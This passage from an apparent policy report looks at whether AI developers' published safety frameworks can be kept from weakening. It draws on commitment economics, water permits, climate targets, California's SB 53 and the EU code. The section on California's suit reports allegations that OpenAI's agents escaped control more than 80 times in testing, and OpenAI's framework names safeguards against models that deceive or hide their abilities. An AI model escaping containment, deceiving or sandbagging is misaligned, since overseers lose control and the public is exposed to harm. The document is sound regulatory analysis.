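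A slightly lower fee of 2.5 would leave the developer with a gain of 0.25, so it would prefer this fee to complete freedom, under which nobody would believe it. But the range of fees that work has shrunk from 2–8 to 2–3. Scepticism gives developers a reason to accept some constraint, and makes it harder for a regulator to choose the right amount.

### Why a company might want to bind itself

Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, illustrated how losing freedom can be an advantage. He imagined a buyer who values a house at $20,000 and wants to pay $16,000, but the seller knows he would go higher. The buyer makes an enforceable bet that costs him $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000, and shows it to the seller. Any higher price would now cost him more than the house is worth to him, so the seller has to accept $16,000 or lose the sale.

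Schelling noted that people can stake their reputation instead of money, but only if others can see both the original position and the final outcome. A developer that silently revises its framework therefore escapes the reputational penalty unless someone compares the versions. Ambiguous promises are similarly weak because the person who made them can reinterpret them and deny having retreated. Even a contract may fail if the other party can be persuaded to waive it. The buyer's bet is worthless if the seller can pay the third party to cancel it, and a large customer might likewise release a developer from a safety term in exchange for a discount.

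*Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) showed that a government can do worse by choosing the best policy at every moment than by following a rule. One example is a flood plain where nobody should build. If people build houses there anyway, the government's best response is to protect them with dams and levees. People know this, so they build, and the government has to pay for flood defences that a firm refusal to build them would have made unnecessary.

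Their main example was inflation. They assumed that unemployment falls below its natural rate only when inflation is higher than people expected:

unemployment = natural rate + λ × (expected inflation − actual inflation)

Here λ is a positive number. A government that decides afresh each time is tempted to create a little surprise inflation. People foresee this and expect higher inflation, so inflation ends up higher than if the government had been required to keep prices stable, and unemployment is no lower.

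A developer with complete freedom to revise its framework has a similar problem. It may sincerely intend to pause if a model proves dangerous, but once it has spent billions on the model, releasing it may look like the best choice. Governments and competitors can anticipate this, so they have little reason to rely on the promise. Kydland and Prescott, however, assumed that everyone agreed on the goal, and their argument did not depend on the government being ignorant of what its policies would do. Developers, by contrast, don't know which thresholds are right. This favours setting a rule in advance for what happens if the evidence changes, provided outsiders can observe whether it has.

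### A model of AI safety rules

*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models commitment between two companies in an AI supply chain. A developer builds a general-purpose model and makes it safe to some degree. A specialist then adapts it for a particular use, such as medicine, and can make it safer. The two share the revenue, which in the simplest version of the paper's model depends only on how safe the final product is. A regulator can set a minimum level of safety for either company or both.

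Suppose that each unit of safety brings in revenue of 4, which the companies split equally, and that each company's cost is the square of the amount of safety it adds.

| Minimum level | Developer adds | Specialist adds | Final safety | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 1.8 for the specialist | 0 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 3.6 | 0.36 |
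| 2 for the developer, 4 for the specialist | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

The second row shows how a weak rule can backfire. The developer knows that the specialist must reach 1.8 whatever happens, so it stops investing in safety and keeps the savings. The product is then less safe than it would be without regulation.

In the third row, both companies earn more than they did without regulation, and the product is twice as safe. Each company pays the full cost of the safety it adds but gets only half of the extra revenue, so without regulation each adds too little. Each would invest more if it could rely on the other to do the same, and the two minimum levels make that possible. Laufer and colleagues describe such regulation as a commitment mechanism.

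This supports the idea that companies can gain from a constraint, but the two companies in the model are partners rather than rivals. Safety also raises their revenue, whereas an AI developer may lose sales by refusing requests or delaying a release. If customers in a race paid only for capability, a safety floor might still make everyone safer, but developers would have less reason to welcome it.

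### The ratchet effect

A company can also respond to a strict system by performing worse than it could. Weitzman (1980), in *The "Ratchet Principle" and Performance Incentives*, wrote that using current performance to set future targets is an almost universal feature of economic planning. A factory that could make 120 tractors a month may make only 100, because if it makes 120, the planners will demand 120 from then on.

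Freixas, Guesnerie and Tirole (1983), in *Planning Under Incomplete Information and the Ratchet Effect*, modelled this as a two-period game. The planner does not know whether a firm's productivity is high or low. It offers a payment that rises with output, observes the firm's output, and sets a new payment for the second period. A highly productive firm earns more if the planner thinks it is probably unproductive, so it may produce less at first to hide its productivity. To discourage this, the planner can offer a larger bonus per unit in the first period than it would if there were no second period.

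The problem arises in this model because the planner cannot commit to how it will revise the scheme. The ratchet effect therefore suggests that regulators should sometimes promise not to use a company's good performance against it. It is not an argument for letting companies withdraw their promises.

If the baseline for judging backsliding is the written safety framework, a developer can do more than it promised without raising its future obligations. But if the baseline is actual practice, a developer that tries monthly tests may have to continue them forever, so it might not try them. Similarly, the invented dye works discharges 6 kilograms of copper under a permit for 10. If regulators treated 6 as the new limit, the owner would have a reason to discharge more.

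Experiments confirm that people sometimes hold back for this reason, and that competition can change the result. *Competition and the Ratchet Effect* (Charness, Kuhn and Villeval, 2011) studied employers who might respond to higher output by demanding more work or cutting pay. It found substantial ratchet effects without competition in the labour market and almost none with it, whether market conditions favoured firms or workers. This is only loosely relevant to AI, because the competition was over workers, whereas rivalry between AI developers gives them a motive to spend less on safety than each other.

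Evidence from real companies also needs careful interpretation. *The Ratchet Effect* (Matejka, Mahlendorf and Schäffer, 2020) used a dynamic model to show that tests in earlier research could detect a ratchet effect where none existed.

### Water dischargers

American discharge permits offer a partial test of both fears, since regulators generally may not loosen a limit once they have set it but can tighten it at renewal. Most owners discharge far less than their limits allow. If they were mainly afraid of revealing how clean they could be, one would expect them to discharge close to those limits.

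Horowitz (2001), in *Over-compliance in Point Source Water Pollution*, examined monthly reports from 1992 to 1999, mostly from sewage works, on discharges of organic pollution that uses up oxygen in rivers. A typical limit was 30 milligrams per litre, but average discharges were often around 6. One explanation is that discharges vary unpredictably, so a plant has to aim low to avoid an accidental violation. Horowitz tested this on 764 plants that showed no sign of a major change in equipment or management. Plants with more variable discharges did pollute less on average, but he estimated that plants would discharge only about 60% of the permitted amount even if their discharges did not vary. He attributed the remaining over-compliance mainly to pressure from local communities. However, between 10% and 25% of the plants were not over-complying, and he doubted that community pressure would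 work in poorer areas.

Penalties also seem to make plants that are already below their pollution limits cut their pollution further. Shimshack and Ward (2007), in *Enforcement and Over-Compliance*, followed 251 large pulp and paper mills in 28 states over 168 months between 1990 and 2004. On average, the mills discharged less than 40% of the oxygen-consuming pollution they were allowed. State authorities issued only 39 relevant fines, averaging about $32,700. When an authority fined one mill, others in the same state cut their discharges over the following year, including many that were already well below their limits. Mills with low typical discharges still risked fines because they had occasional bad months, and they accounted for about half of the violations for this type of pollution.

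Over-compliance shows that plants can perform well under firm limits, but not that they freely accept strict ones. An owner might discharge 6 kilograms of copper and still fight to keep a permit for 10 to preserve the margin. Similarly, an AI developer could run demanding tests while promising only easy ones. The public would be safer than its framework implied, but only while the developer chose to keep running the demanding tests.

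#### Fear of tighter permits

The prospect of a tighter permit does not always discourage good performance. In *Does Ambient Water Quality Affect the Stringency of Regulations?*, Chakraborti and McConnell (2012) studied permits for 100 plants in Maryland, Virginia and Pennsylvania from 1990 to 2004. When dissolved oxygen, their measure of water quality, fell by 1 milligram per litre, regulators lowered permit limits by about 5. In *Do plants' emissions respond to ambient environmental quality?*, Chakraborti (2016) found that plants reduced their pollution by 0.35% when past water quality downstream fell by 1%. They may have wanted to avoid the stricter permits that a dirtier river would bring.

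This is the opposite of a ratchet, because a plant that pollutes less is less likely to have its permit tightened. AI regulators could copy the principle by raising requirements when incidents or new capabilities show that the risk has grown, not whenever a developer does better than it promised.

Some operators complain that regulators punish early effort. NACWA, a trade association for wastewater utilities, described a Massachusetts utility that voluntarily invested in removing nitrogen in 1995. Its draft permit, the first update in 17 years, included nitrogen limits that would still require expensive upgrades. The case explains why a utility might wait for a legal requirement before investing, but it does not show that regulators imposed the limits because of the earlier investment, since they may have wanted to reduce nitrogen in the river anyway.

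Minnesota passed a law in 2016 to address this fear. Wastewater plants that voluntarily install biological treatment for nitrogen and phosphorus, and accept a limit on nitrogen, can get a guarantee that the state will not tighten their limits on either nutrient. The guarantee lasts for 20 years or the expected life of the equipment, whichever is shorter, according to the Minnesota Pollution Control Agency's *Regulatory certainty for nutrient removal in wastewater treatment* (2025). The statute also lets some towns that already had nitrogen treatment join, so that they don't lose out by having acted early (Minnesota Revisor of Statutes, 2017).

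The Minnesota scheme binds the regulator in exchange for a promise from the plant. A similar bargain could make AI developers more willing to accept a lock, but 20 years would be far too long. Even a one-year guarantee could be dangerous if a new model had unexpected capabilities, so it would need an exception for emergencies. Unlike AI developers, water plants also have few direct competitors, because a town cannot easily switch to another sewage works when its own becomes more expensive.

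### Pension freezes and trade clauses

The decline of traditional pensions looks at first like a clear case of the chilling effect. Many American employers have frozen their plans, so employees keep the pension they have already earned but build up nothing more. The anti-cutback rule allows this.

The cause is disputed. Congress introduced the main protection in 1974, but the large wave of freezes came decades later. In the meantime, people lived longer, interest rates fell, and new accounting and funding rules made pensions look more expensive or required employers to pay in more. Employers could also offer 401(k) savings plans, which leave the investment risk with the employee. Over the same decades, many employers also cut back health cover for retirees, which the anti-cutback rule never protected. If companies retreated from both kinds of promise, the rule is unlikely to fully explain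 the pension freezes.

Employees with long service kept most of the pension they had earned, while new recruits often got no traditional pension at all. Similarly, a rule that protected only the safeguards on existing AI models could leave new models with fewer safeguards or none.

Governments continued to accept trade agreement clauses against weakening labour and environmental protection after these clauses became more common and more strictly worded, which suggests that locking promises does not discourage governments from making them. But no panel seems to have found a breach of such a clause, so governments may have signed because they expected it to constrain them little.

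Econometrics can only partly settle the question. Researchers can compare emissions or working conditions in countries with and without such clauses, but governments that already intend to raise their standards may be the most willing to sign. The clauses also tend to come with lower tariffs, technical aid and diplomatic pressure, each of which can affect the outcome. Even a convincing estimate of a clause's effect on pollution would not show whether it had discouraged governments from promising more. That would require evidence of what they would have promised without it.

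### Climate targets that disappeared

Corporate climate targets are a closer match for safety frameworks, because companies set them voluntarily and can usually drop them. *Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes* (Jiang, Kim and Lu, 2025) examines 1,041 firms with targets that ended in 2020. The firms had reported these targets to CDP, which runs the largest system for disclosing corporate climate data. Each target ran for more than three years and covered at least 80% of the firm's direct emissions or of the emissions from the energy it bought.

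By the firms' own reports, 633 (61%) achieved their targets and 88 (8%) failed. The other 320 (31%) stopped reporting on the target before disclosing a result, although they continued to report to CDP. Jiang and colleagues call these targets "disappeared". Only 15% of them disappeared in 2020, so the pandemic does not explain most of them.

Some of these firms had replaced the old target with a more ambitious one for a later year. As a group, they did not cut emissions significantly less than the firms that succeeded. But Columbia News Service's *How Companies are Shifting Climate Goalposts and Evading Accountability* (2025) reports that, of 117 firms with targets for absolute emissions, 63% would have missed them. The researchers' agreement with CDP prevents them from naming the firms, so outsiders cannot look them up.

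#### Rewards without penalties

Media sentiment and environmental ratings improved significantly after firms announced a target, although share prices did not react. Jiang and colleagues generally found no penalty for missing the target in share prices, media sentiment, ratings or shareholder proposals. Of the 88 firms that failed, only three received media coverage for it, and all three had admitted the failure themselves. The researchers found no coverage of the targets that disappeared.

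Shares in two of the three, Kraft Heinz and FedEx, fell by about 6% and 4% relative to their expected performance in the days around the news. Two cases prove very little, but they suggest an awkward incentive, since a company that admits missing a target may suffer more than one that stops mentioning it.

The results resemble the free-revision row of the worked example, in which the audience rewards a promise without checking whether the company keeps it. They also suggest that easy promises attract less serious companies. Firms that set targets in later years tended to have worse environmental performance, which would make sense if they had noticed that nobody was punishing failure. However, the example predicts that a company free to leave will never keep its promise, whereas most of these firms said they had kept theirs. Some targets may have cost little to meet, and some managers presumably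 cared about meeting them.

In countries with mandatory environmental disclosure, 34% of firms let their targets disappear, compared with 22% elsewhere. Jiang and colleagues suggest that firms under more pressure may find it less damaging to drop a target than to miss it. Alternatively, claims of success may be less reliable where disclosure is not mandatory. Either way, requiring AI developers to publish a safety framework may achieve little unless they must also account for every commitment in the previous version.

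The study cannot measure how many firms would have set targets if they had been unable to drop them, because its sample includes only firms that made a promise. These firms were larger and had better environmental records than others reporting to CDP. AI developers also get more scrutiny. A journalist can follow a dozen frameworks much more easily than a thousand climate targets, so a developer's lapsed promise is more likely to become news. But reputation may matter less to a developer that thinks it is about to fall behind its competitors.

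### Early signs among AI developers

California's law offers a rough test of the chilling effect in AI, because since January 2026 it has required large developers to follow the frameworks they publish. Zhu counts 121 commitments added in the six traced revisions after the law took effect, up from 52 in the six before, whereas a chilling effect might have reduced additions. Meta made 57 of the later additions, but the other developers' 64 still exceeded the earlier total. Developers also loosened or removed a slightly smaller share of the commitments they changed after the law took effect, about 72% compared with 78% before.

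This is weak evidence, partly because there were so few revisions. The law requires some new content, so developers may have added commitments because they had to. It also lets them revise their frameworks, which makes it much milder than a lock. And a count cannot show whether companies avoided the promises that would constrain them most. Anthropic dropped its implied pause eight weeks after the law took effect, though it gave other reasons. When OpenAI and Anthropic later delayed training, they announced the delays in blog posts and essays instead of writing them into their frameworks. They may have done this to act quickly, or to avoid binding themselves.

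## Legal texts and first enforcement: what AI law requires when a framework changes

California can now fine a developer for breaking a promise in its framework, but the developer can usually avoid a fine by rewriting the promise first. New York has taken much the same approach. The EU's code of practice is somewhat stricter, because a revised framework still has to meet a minimum standard.

### California's Senate Bill 53

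Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, a year after he vetoed a stricter bill. The law firm Goodwin (2025) described it as the first frontier AI safety law in the United States. It took effect on 1 January 2026. The main duties apply to developers that have trained, or begun training, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and whose revenue, including that of affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous year.

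The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires these companies to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a safety framework. The framework must describe their approach to ten subjects, including thresholds, mitigations, outside testing, the security of model weights and the risks of using models internally. Developers decide what to say on each subject, so a company with very high thresholds and modest safeguards could probably meet this requirement by addressing all ten.

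Developers must review their frameworks at least once a year. If they make a "material modification", they must publish the new version "and a justification for that modification within 30 days". The law firm DLA Piper (2025) points out that the law does not define a material modification. No clause forbids developers from weakening a framework, and they do not have to list their changes, identify the ones that loosen a commitment, or show that the new version protects the public as well as the old one did.

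The 30-day period also appears to let an AI developer publish a revision after adopting it, whereas American pension law requires employers to give notice before they cut future benefits. A developer might drop a required test on 1 March, release a model on 10 March and publish the new framework on 30 March. For almost three weeks, outsiders would be checking the release against a text the developer had already abandoned. The state could argue that a framework counts only once it is public, since the developer must both publish and comply with it, but the statute does not settle the point.

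SB 53 also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk or whether it complies with its framework. A developer that described the removal of a test as a clarification might break this rule. However, the rule exempts reasonable statements made in good faith, and an omission is harder to challenge than a false statement.

The law's whistleblower protections may be more useful. Staff who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents can report violations to the attorney general, and the developer may not retaliate. These staff would often be the first to know that the developer had stopped running a test it still promised to run. If the developer had deleted the promise, staff would have no violation to report, but they could still report a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety.

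#### The incentive to revise first

Only the attorney general can sue for a penalty under these provisions. The penalty depends on severity, up to $1 million per violation, and applies to developers that break their own frameworks, fail to publish a required document or make misleading statements. For the smallest company covered, one maximum fine would be about 0.2% of a year's revenue. The statute does not specify how to count violations, so the total could be larger if each release or each day counted separately.

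A developer that expects to miss a commitment therefore has a reason to change it. If SB 53 had applied in 2024, Anthropic could have been fined for finishing a round of tests three days late, but not for then doubling the interval between rounds.

In the worked example about exit fees, a moderate fee made the developer keep its promise when doing so was cheap. SB 53's fine cannot have this effect, because the developer can soften the promise at a lower cost than breaking it. Raising the fine alone would not help. It would raise the cost of breaking a promise but not of softening one, and developers would soften precise promises first, since these are the easiest to break.

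The law does place some constraints on revision. A developer cannot use a new version to excuse a past violation, and it has to state its reasons on the record. Some companies may keep a commitment because they would be embarrassed to explain dropping it. But Zhu found no fall in the share of unannounced changes after the law took effect.

### New York, Illinois and the European Union

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December. Amendments then made it similar to California's law.

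| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | EU AI Act and code of practice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 |
| If the framework changes | Publish it with a justification within 30 days | Much the same | Write a changelog and give the AI Office the full text within five business days |
| Enforcer | Attorney general | Attorney general | European Commission, through its AI Office |
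| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Is weakening forbidden? | No | No | Not as such, but the framework must be "at least state-of-the-art" |

Illinois has also enacted a law of this type, SB 315. *Toward a Federal Framework*, the Washington think tank CSIS's comparison of nine laws, bills and voluntary schemes, describes it as similar to the California and New York laws but with mandatory third-party evaluation. California's legislators added such a requirement to SB 53 in July 2025 and removed it before the final vote. New York's legislators removed one from their bill after fierce opposition. An outside evaluator could find broken promises that the public would miss. But an evaluator who checks only whether a developer follows its current framework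 would not flag a promise the developer has removed from it.

The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and mitigate systemic risks, and the code of practice is a voluntary way of showing that they do. Each time a signatory to the code updates its framework, it must explain in a changelog how and why the text has changed. It must also give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of confirming the update. The Act's duty to mitigate risk applies whatever the framework contains, so a signatory that deleted an important safeguard could break the law even if it fully documented the change.

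How far "state-of-the-art" prevents weakening depends on how the AI Office interprets it. If the office based the standard on what leading developers currently do, those developers could lower it by all weakening their safeguards together. If the office based it on which safeguards are technically possible, the standard would rise as the science improved, and a developer could not cite a rival's weaker framework as an excuse.

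European fines could also be far larger. A developer with annual revenue of $20 billion could be fined up to $600 million, compared with $1 million per violation in California. But the Commission has had the power to fine these developers for only four months, and it does not seem to have taken any public action over a weakened framework.

### GPT-5.3-Codex and the meaning of a safeguard

The first public dispute under SB 53 was about what a framework required. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. OpenAI said in its safety report that this was the first launch it had treated as High capability in cybersecurity. It had no definitive evidence that the model reached the High threshold, but it applied the associated safeguards.

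OpenAI's framework requires special protections against models that act deceptively, sabotage safety research or hide their abilities. The Midas Project, a watchdog, said the High rating triggered this requirement, but OpenAI did not appear to have put the protections in place before the release (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*).

OpenAI replied that it needed them only if high cyber risk occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It called the framework's wording ambiguous and said it had clarified the intended meaning in the safety report. Its tests and its Safety Advisory Group indicated that the model lacked this autonomy, although OpenAI acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure it. The Midas Project responded that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model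 had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, did not find the wording ambiguous. He also pointed out that OpenAI could have updated its plan before the release. If it had added the condition about autonomy and published a justification, it could have released the same model with the same safeguards, and the watchdog would have had much less to complain about. Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, similarly said that SB 53 requires little, since a company can choose its own plan, "changing it as needed, but not violating or lying about it".

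OpenAI's approach also shows how a developer can alter a commitment without revising its framework. If the explanation in the safety report changed what the framework required, rather than only clarifying the text, it was arguably a material modification that OpenAI had to justify. The law does not define "material modification", so the case could depend on how that term is interpreted. A regulator could avoid this problem by applying the stricter reading of an ambiguous safeguard until the developer amends the text. Courts often take a similar approach to unclear contracts, interpreting them against the party that drafted them, and developers write their frameworks alone.

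California's attorney general would neither confirm nor deny an investigation into the allegation, and no public penalty seems to have followed. Fortune (2026) reported in July that the Hugging Face break-in had raised new questions about whether OpenAI was complying with the same safeguard.

### California's suit against OpenAI

Attorney General Rob Bonta did act on the break-in itself. He announced an investigation in September 2026 and served OpenAI with a subpoena at the end of the month (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). On 16 November he sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco.

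The caption of the California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites California's Unfair Competition Law and a public nuisance statute, but not SB 53. Attorney General Bonta alleges that OpenAI assured the public it monitored its models closely and tested them in secure environments. He also alleges that the company failed to comply with its own internal policies and, in the weeks before the attack, ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped. OpenAI acknowledged to his office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) notes that, according to the complaint, it had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents.

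OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the state was singling out the company for a problem that every major AI laboratory had identified. He also said that OpenAI had strengthened its safeguards and published technical and independent reports about the incident (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

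The Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices. An "unlawful" practice is generally one that another law forbids, so Bonta could still use a violation of SB 53 to support his case. But he may not need one, since the older laws also cover promises made outside a framework, including in blog posts. They can also apply to harms well below SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk, which requires a single incident to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage.

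Bonta wants civil penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, the two defendants would owe $400,000 in total. California courts have sometimes counted each misleading statement or each person misled as a violation, which could produce a much larger sum. Bonta also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged violations.

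An injunction would be the most important remedy for preventing backsliding. Bonta's case is about the difference between what OpenAI promised and what it did, so a victory would not in itself stop the company from promising less in future. But if the court ordered OpenAI to keep certain tests isolated from the internet, the company would have to persuade the court to change the order before dropping that safeguard, even if it had published a new framework.

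Florida had already sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 1 June. PPC Land (2026) lists claims for deceptive trade practices, negligence, fraudulent misrepresentation and public nuisance, with penalties of up to $10,000 per violation. *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*, from the Florida Attorney General's Office, focuses on the marketing of ChatGPT, including to children, and alleges that the company suppressed internal safety warnings. Like California, Florida is relying on laws that apply to any business.

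### When a company rewrites a promise to its customers

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the national ban on unfair and deceptive business practices, has acted against a company that revised a promise to its customers. Gateway Learning, the company behind the *Hooked on Phonics* reading programme, had promised not to share customers' personal information without their consent. It began renting the information to marketers, then rewrote its privacy policy to allow this. The FTC alleged that applying the new policy to information collected under the old one was unfair. In a 2004 settlement, the company gave up the $4,608 it had earned and agreed to get customers' consent before applying such a change retroactively.

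The FTC brought a similar claim in 2023 against Vitagene, a genetic testing company that had widened its data sharing. In 2024 the FTC warned AI companies that quietly changing their terms to use customers' data in new ways could be unfair or deceptive.

These cases protect customers roughly as the anti-cutback rule protects pensions. A company can offer worse terms in future, but the old promise still applies to what people handed over while relying on it. A business that signed a one-year contract because a developer promised certain safeguards might make a comparable argument if the developer removed them after three months. Members of the public, who have no such contract, would find that argument much harder to make.

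Ordinary deception law applies more broadly and prohibits a developer from advertising a safeguard it has stopped using. But the developer can correct the deception by withdrawing the claim, so the law again penalises a broken promise more readily than an openly weakened one.

Investors may have a stronger claim than the public because they can point to a financial loss. Massey Energy, an American coal company, had assured shareholders that it was committed to safety. In 2010 an explosion at its Upper Big Branch mine killed 29 people, and the company's share price fell. Shareholders sued, alleging that Massey had misled them about its safety record, and its new owner agreed to pay $265 million to settle.

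A listed AI developer could face a similar claim if it misrepresented its safeguards and its shares fell when the truth came out. However, courts often dismiss claims based on vague aspirations, which gives companies another reason to write "aim to" instead of "will". Investors would also have little to sue over if the company disclosed that it was weakening its safeguards and its shares rose because it could release models faster.

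### Promises made to two attorneys general

In October 2025 OpenAI made some of its safety promises to officials who could enforce them, the attorneys general of California and Delaware. OpenAI was restructuring as a public benefit corporation, which must consider a public purpose as well as profit, and both attorneys general could have opposed the plan. They let it proceed after OpenAI made commitments about safety and governance. Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), relaying a Politico report, describes California's agreement as binding. One term requires an internal committee to review the safety and security of each model.

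The committee can demand further safeguards or halt a release, even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. This gives some protection against a weaker framework, because the committee would keep these powers if OpenAI raised a threshold. OpenAI also cannot rewrite the agreement alone.

But the agreement secures a decision-making process without fixing a level of protection. The committee belongs to OpenAI's own foundation, and it may approve a release under a looser standard. The states also had unusual leverage because OpenAI needed their cooperation to restructure. Most developers do not need a state's approval to revise their frameworks.

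### A floor that can only rise

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, proposed in August 2026 that a federal regulator set minimum standards for frameworks and never lower the level of protection. The rules in ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* would apply to developers that have trained or begun training a model with at least 10²⁶ operations and spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. The regulator would review the standards regularly, drawing on developers' practices, government analysis and independent research.

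Each framework would have to cover five risk areas: weapons of mass destruction and explosives, cyberattacks, automated AI research, harmful manipulation, and models that act outside human control. The regulator could add areas but not remove them. OpenAI therefore could not have dropped persuasion from its framework without covering it elsewhere, at least for the large-scale influence operations that ARI includes under manipulation.

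ARI wants standards that "never fall below a level already set", but it would let the regulator relax technical requirements if safety research made this possible without leaving the public a lower safety margin than in the previous cycle. For instance, a standard might require two employees to approve every use of a model's weights. If new hardware made theft as difficult with one approver as with two, the regulator could drop the second. This is similar to letting an air-quality agency replace one control with another that is at least as stringent.

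The margin is hard to measure without an agreed unit of safety. The regulator might have to rely on expert judgement, and under political pressure it could conclude that almost any relaxation preserved the margin. ARI's rule binds the regulator, much as the Clean Water Act restricts the authorities that renew permits, so the rule's strength would depend on whether outsiders could challenge such a finding in court.

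The floor would prevent backsliding only on commitments it already includes, although ARI writes that it would ensure that developers "cannot backslide on safety commitments". If the regulator required tests every six months and a developer promised them every three, the developer could still move to six. It would lose that option only if the regulator adopted the three-month interval in the next cycle.

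ARI expects this because a developer that demonstrates a stronger measure could prompt the regulator to require it. That might discourage developers from demonstrating such measures, as in the ratchet effect, although the requirement would also bind their competitors.

#### Who checks, and what happens during a dispute

ARI distinguishes compliance assurance, which establishes whether a developer follows its framework, from adequacy assurance, which establishes whether the framework meets the federal standards. The government would do both at first. Accredited private verifiers might later take over much of the compliance work, but the government would always judge adequacy itself. SB 53 deals with compliance and has no real equivalent of the adequacy test.

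The proposal would also require a developer to stop further development or deployment while the adequacy of a safeguard was in dispute. In the GPT-5.3-Codex case, the argument came after OpenAI had released the model. Under ARI's rule, a developer would have a strong reason to write clear safeguards and settle doubts early. The regulator would need some way to dismiss weak objections quickly, or competitors and campaigners could use them to delay a release.

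Senior officials could order an immediate halt in response to severe and imminent dangers that the standards did not cover. The order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. This process is much faster than any of the trade disputes over labour law, and it lets the developer appeal to a judge.

The whole scheme would end after nine years unless Congress renewed it. This would let legislators discard rules that no longer suited the technology, but a floor designed never to be lowered could also disappear because Congress failed to act.

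### Federal bills and the developers' own proposals

A federal law could also lower protection by overriding state law. In 2025 Congress considered a ten-year moratorium on state AI legislation but dropped it. President Trump then created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. According to CSIS, the White House recommended a light-touch national law in March 2026 that would pre-empt existing and future state bills. If such a law replaced SB 53 and only required developers to publish their frameworks, developers would no longer have a legal duty to follow them. Their commitments would then be easier to break, even if the frameworks stayed the same.

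California could do little about this. SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts it or where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with the federal government. Under ARI's alternative, complying with federal rules would satisfy only those state requirements that are no stricter, so states could keep stricter ones. With a similar aim, EU labour directives forbid governments to use a new minimum standard as a reason for reducing existing protection.

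Some proposals in Congress would impose requirements that developers could not escape by rewriting their frameworks. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would require developers of advanced systems to take part in a government testing programme before deployment. But government tests would not replace other parts of a framework, such as internal security or a promise to pause training.

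The federal government already intervenes in releases without such a law. CSIS notes that officials became more concerned about safety after Anthropic restricted the release of its Mythos model in April 2026. An executive order in June set up voluntary government access to models before release. The same month, the government used export controls to block non-US citizens from using two of Anthropic's models. ARI claims that the administration regularly uses unspecified criteria to prevent releases. These interventions may stop a dangerous model, but developers and the public cannot tell what level of protection the government requires, or whether that level has fallen.

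In *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*, Lehane (2025) asked California Governor Gavin Newsom, on OpenAI's behalf, to treat developers as complying with state law if they signed the EU's code or a safety agreement with a federal agency. The proposal would have spared developers overlapping rules, but it could have let them satisfy a compulsory law through a voluntary commitment.

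California accepted a much narrower version. Its Office of Emergency Services may let developers follow a federal rule on reporting safety incidents instead of the state's, if the federal rule is substantially equivalent or stricter. A developer that chooses this option and breaks the federal rule also violates SB 53. The option does not cover the duty to follow a framework.

Anthropic's 2025 model for legislation, the Frontier Model Transparency Framework, focuses on disclosure by the largest developers. CSIS counted it among the lightest of the nine approaches it compared and was surprised that Anthropic had left out measures to protect model weights. ARI reports that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had each published a blueprint for a federal law by August 2026.

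CSIS found that the most demanding state bills had failed, while modest ones that mirrored industry practice had become law. Such laws are easier to pass because companies already do most of what they require. But SB 53 made the industry's practice of publishing frameworks a legal duty without requiring developers to maintain the level of protection those frameworks had reached, so when developers lower their commitments, the law requires less of them.

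## A test: applying the legal rules to five documented revisions

California's law would have allowed all five revisions tested here, as long as the developer published them with a justification. Environmental, labour and trade law offer stricter models. This section applies each of the six rules below as if it had bound the developer at the time of the revision.

| Rule | What it forbids | Who could complain | Usual remedy |
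| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Permit-style lock | Loosening a commitment, unless a listed exception applies | Anyone the change could harm | A court restores the old commitment |
| Accrued benefits only | Reducing protection on models already released | Customers who use those models | The old safeguards stay on those models |
| Notice and reasons | Changing a commitment without explaining what changed and why | A regulator | The old text applies until the developer explains |
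| Proven effect | Weakening that gives the developer a competitive advantage | A government | A penalty on the developer's sales |
| General principle | Significant weakening without good justification | Public-interest groups | A court suspends or cancels the change |
| Rising floor | Falling below a public minimum, which the regulator may raise but not lower | A regulator | An order to meet the minimum |

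xAI revised its framework four times without explaining anything. The results for xAI concern its most visible loss, the limit on dishonesty that it removed in June 2026.

| Revision | Permit-style lock | Accrued benefits only | Notice and reasons | Proven effect | General principle | Rising floor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic's insider footnote | Probably blocked | Probably allowed | Probably allowed | Allowed | Unclear | Blocked if the floor covers staff with access to weights |
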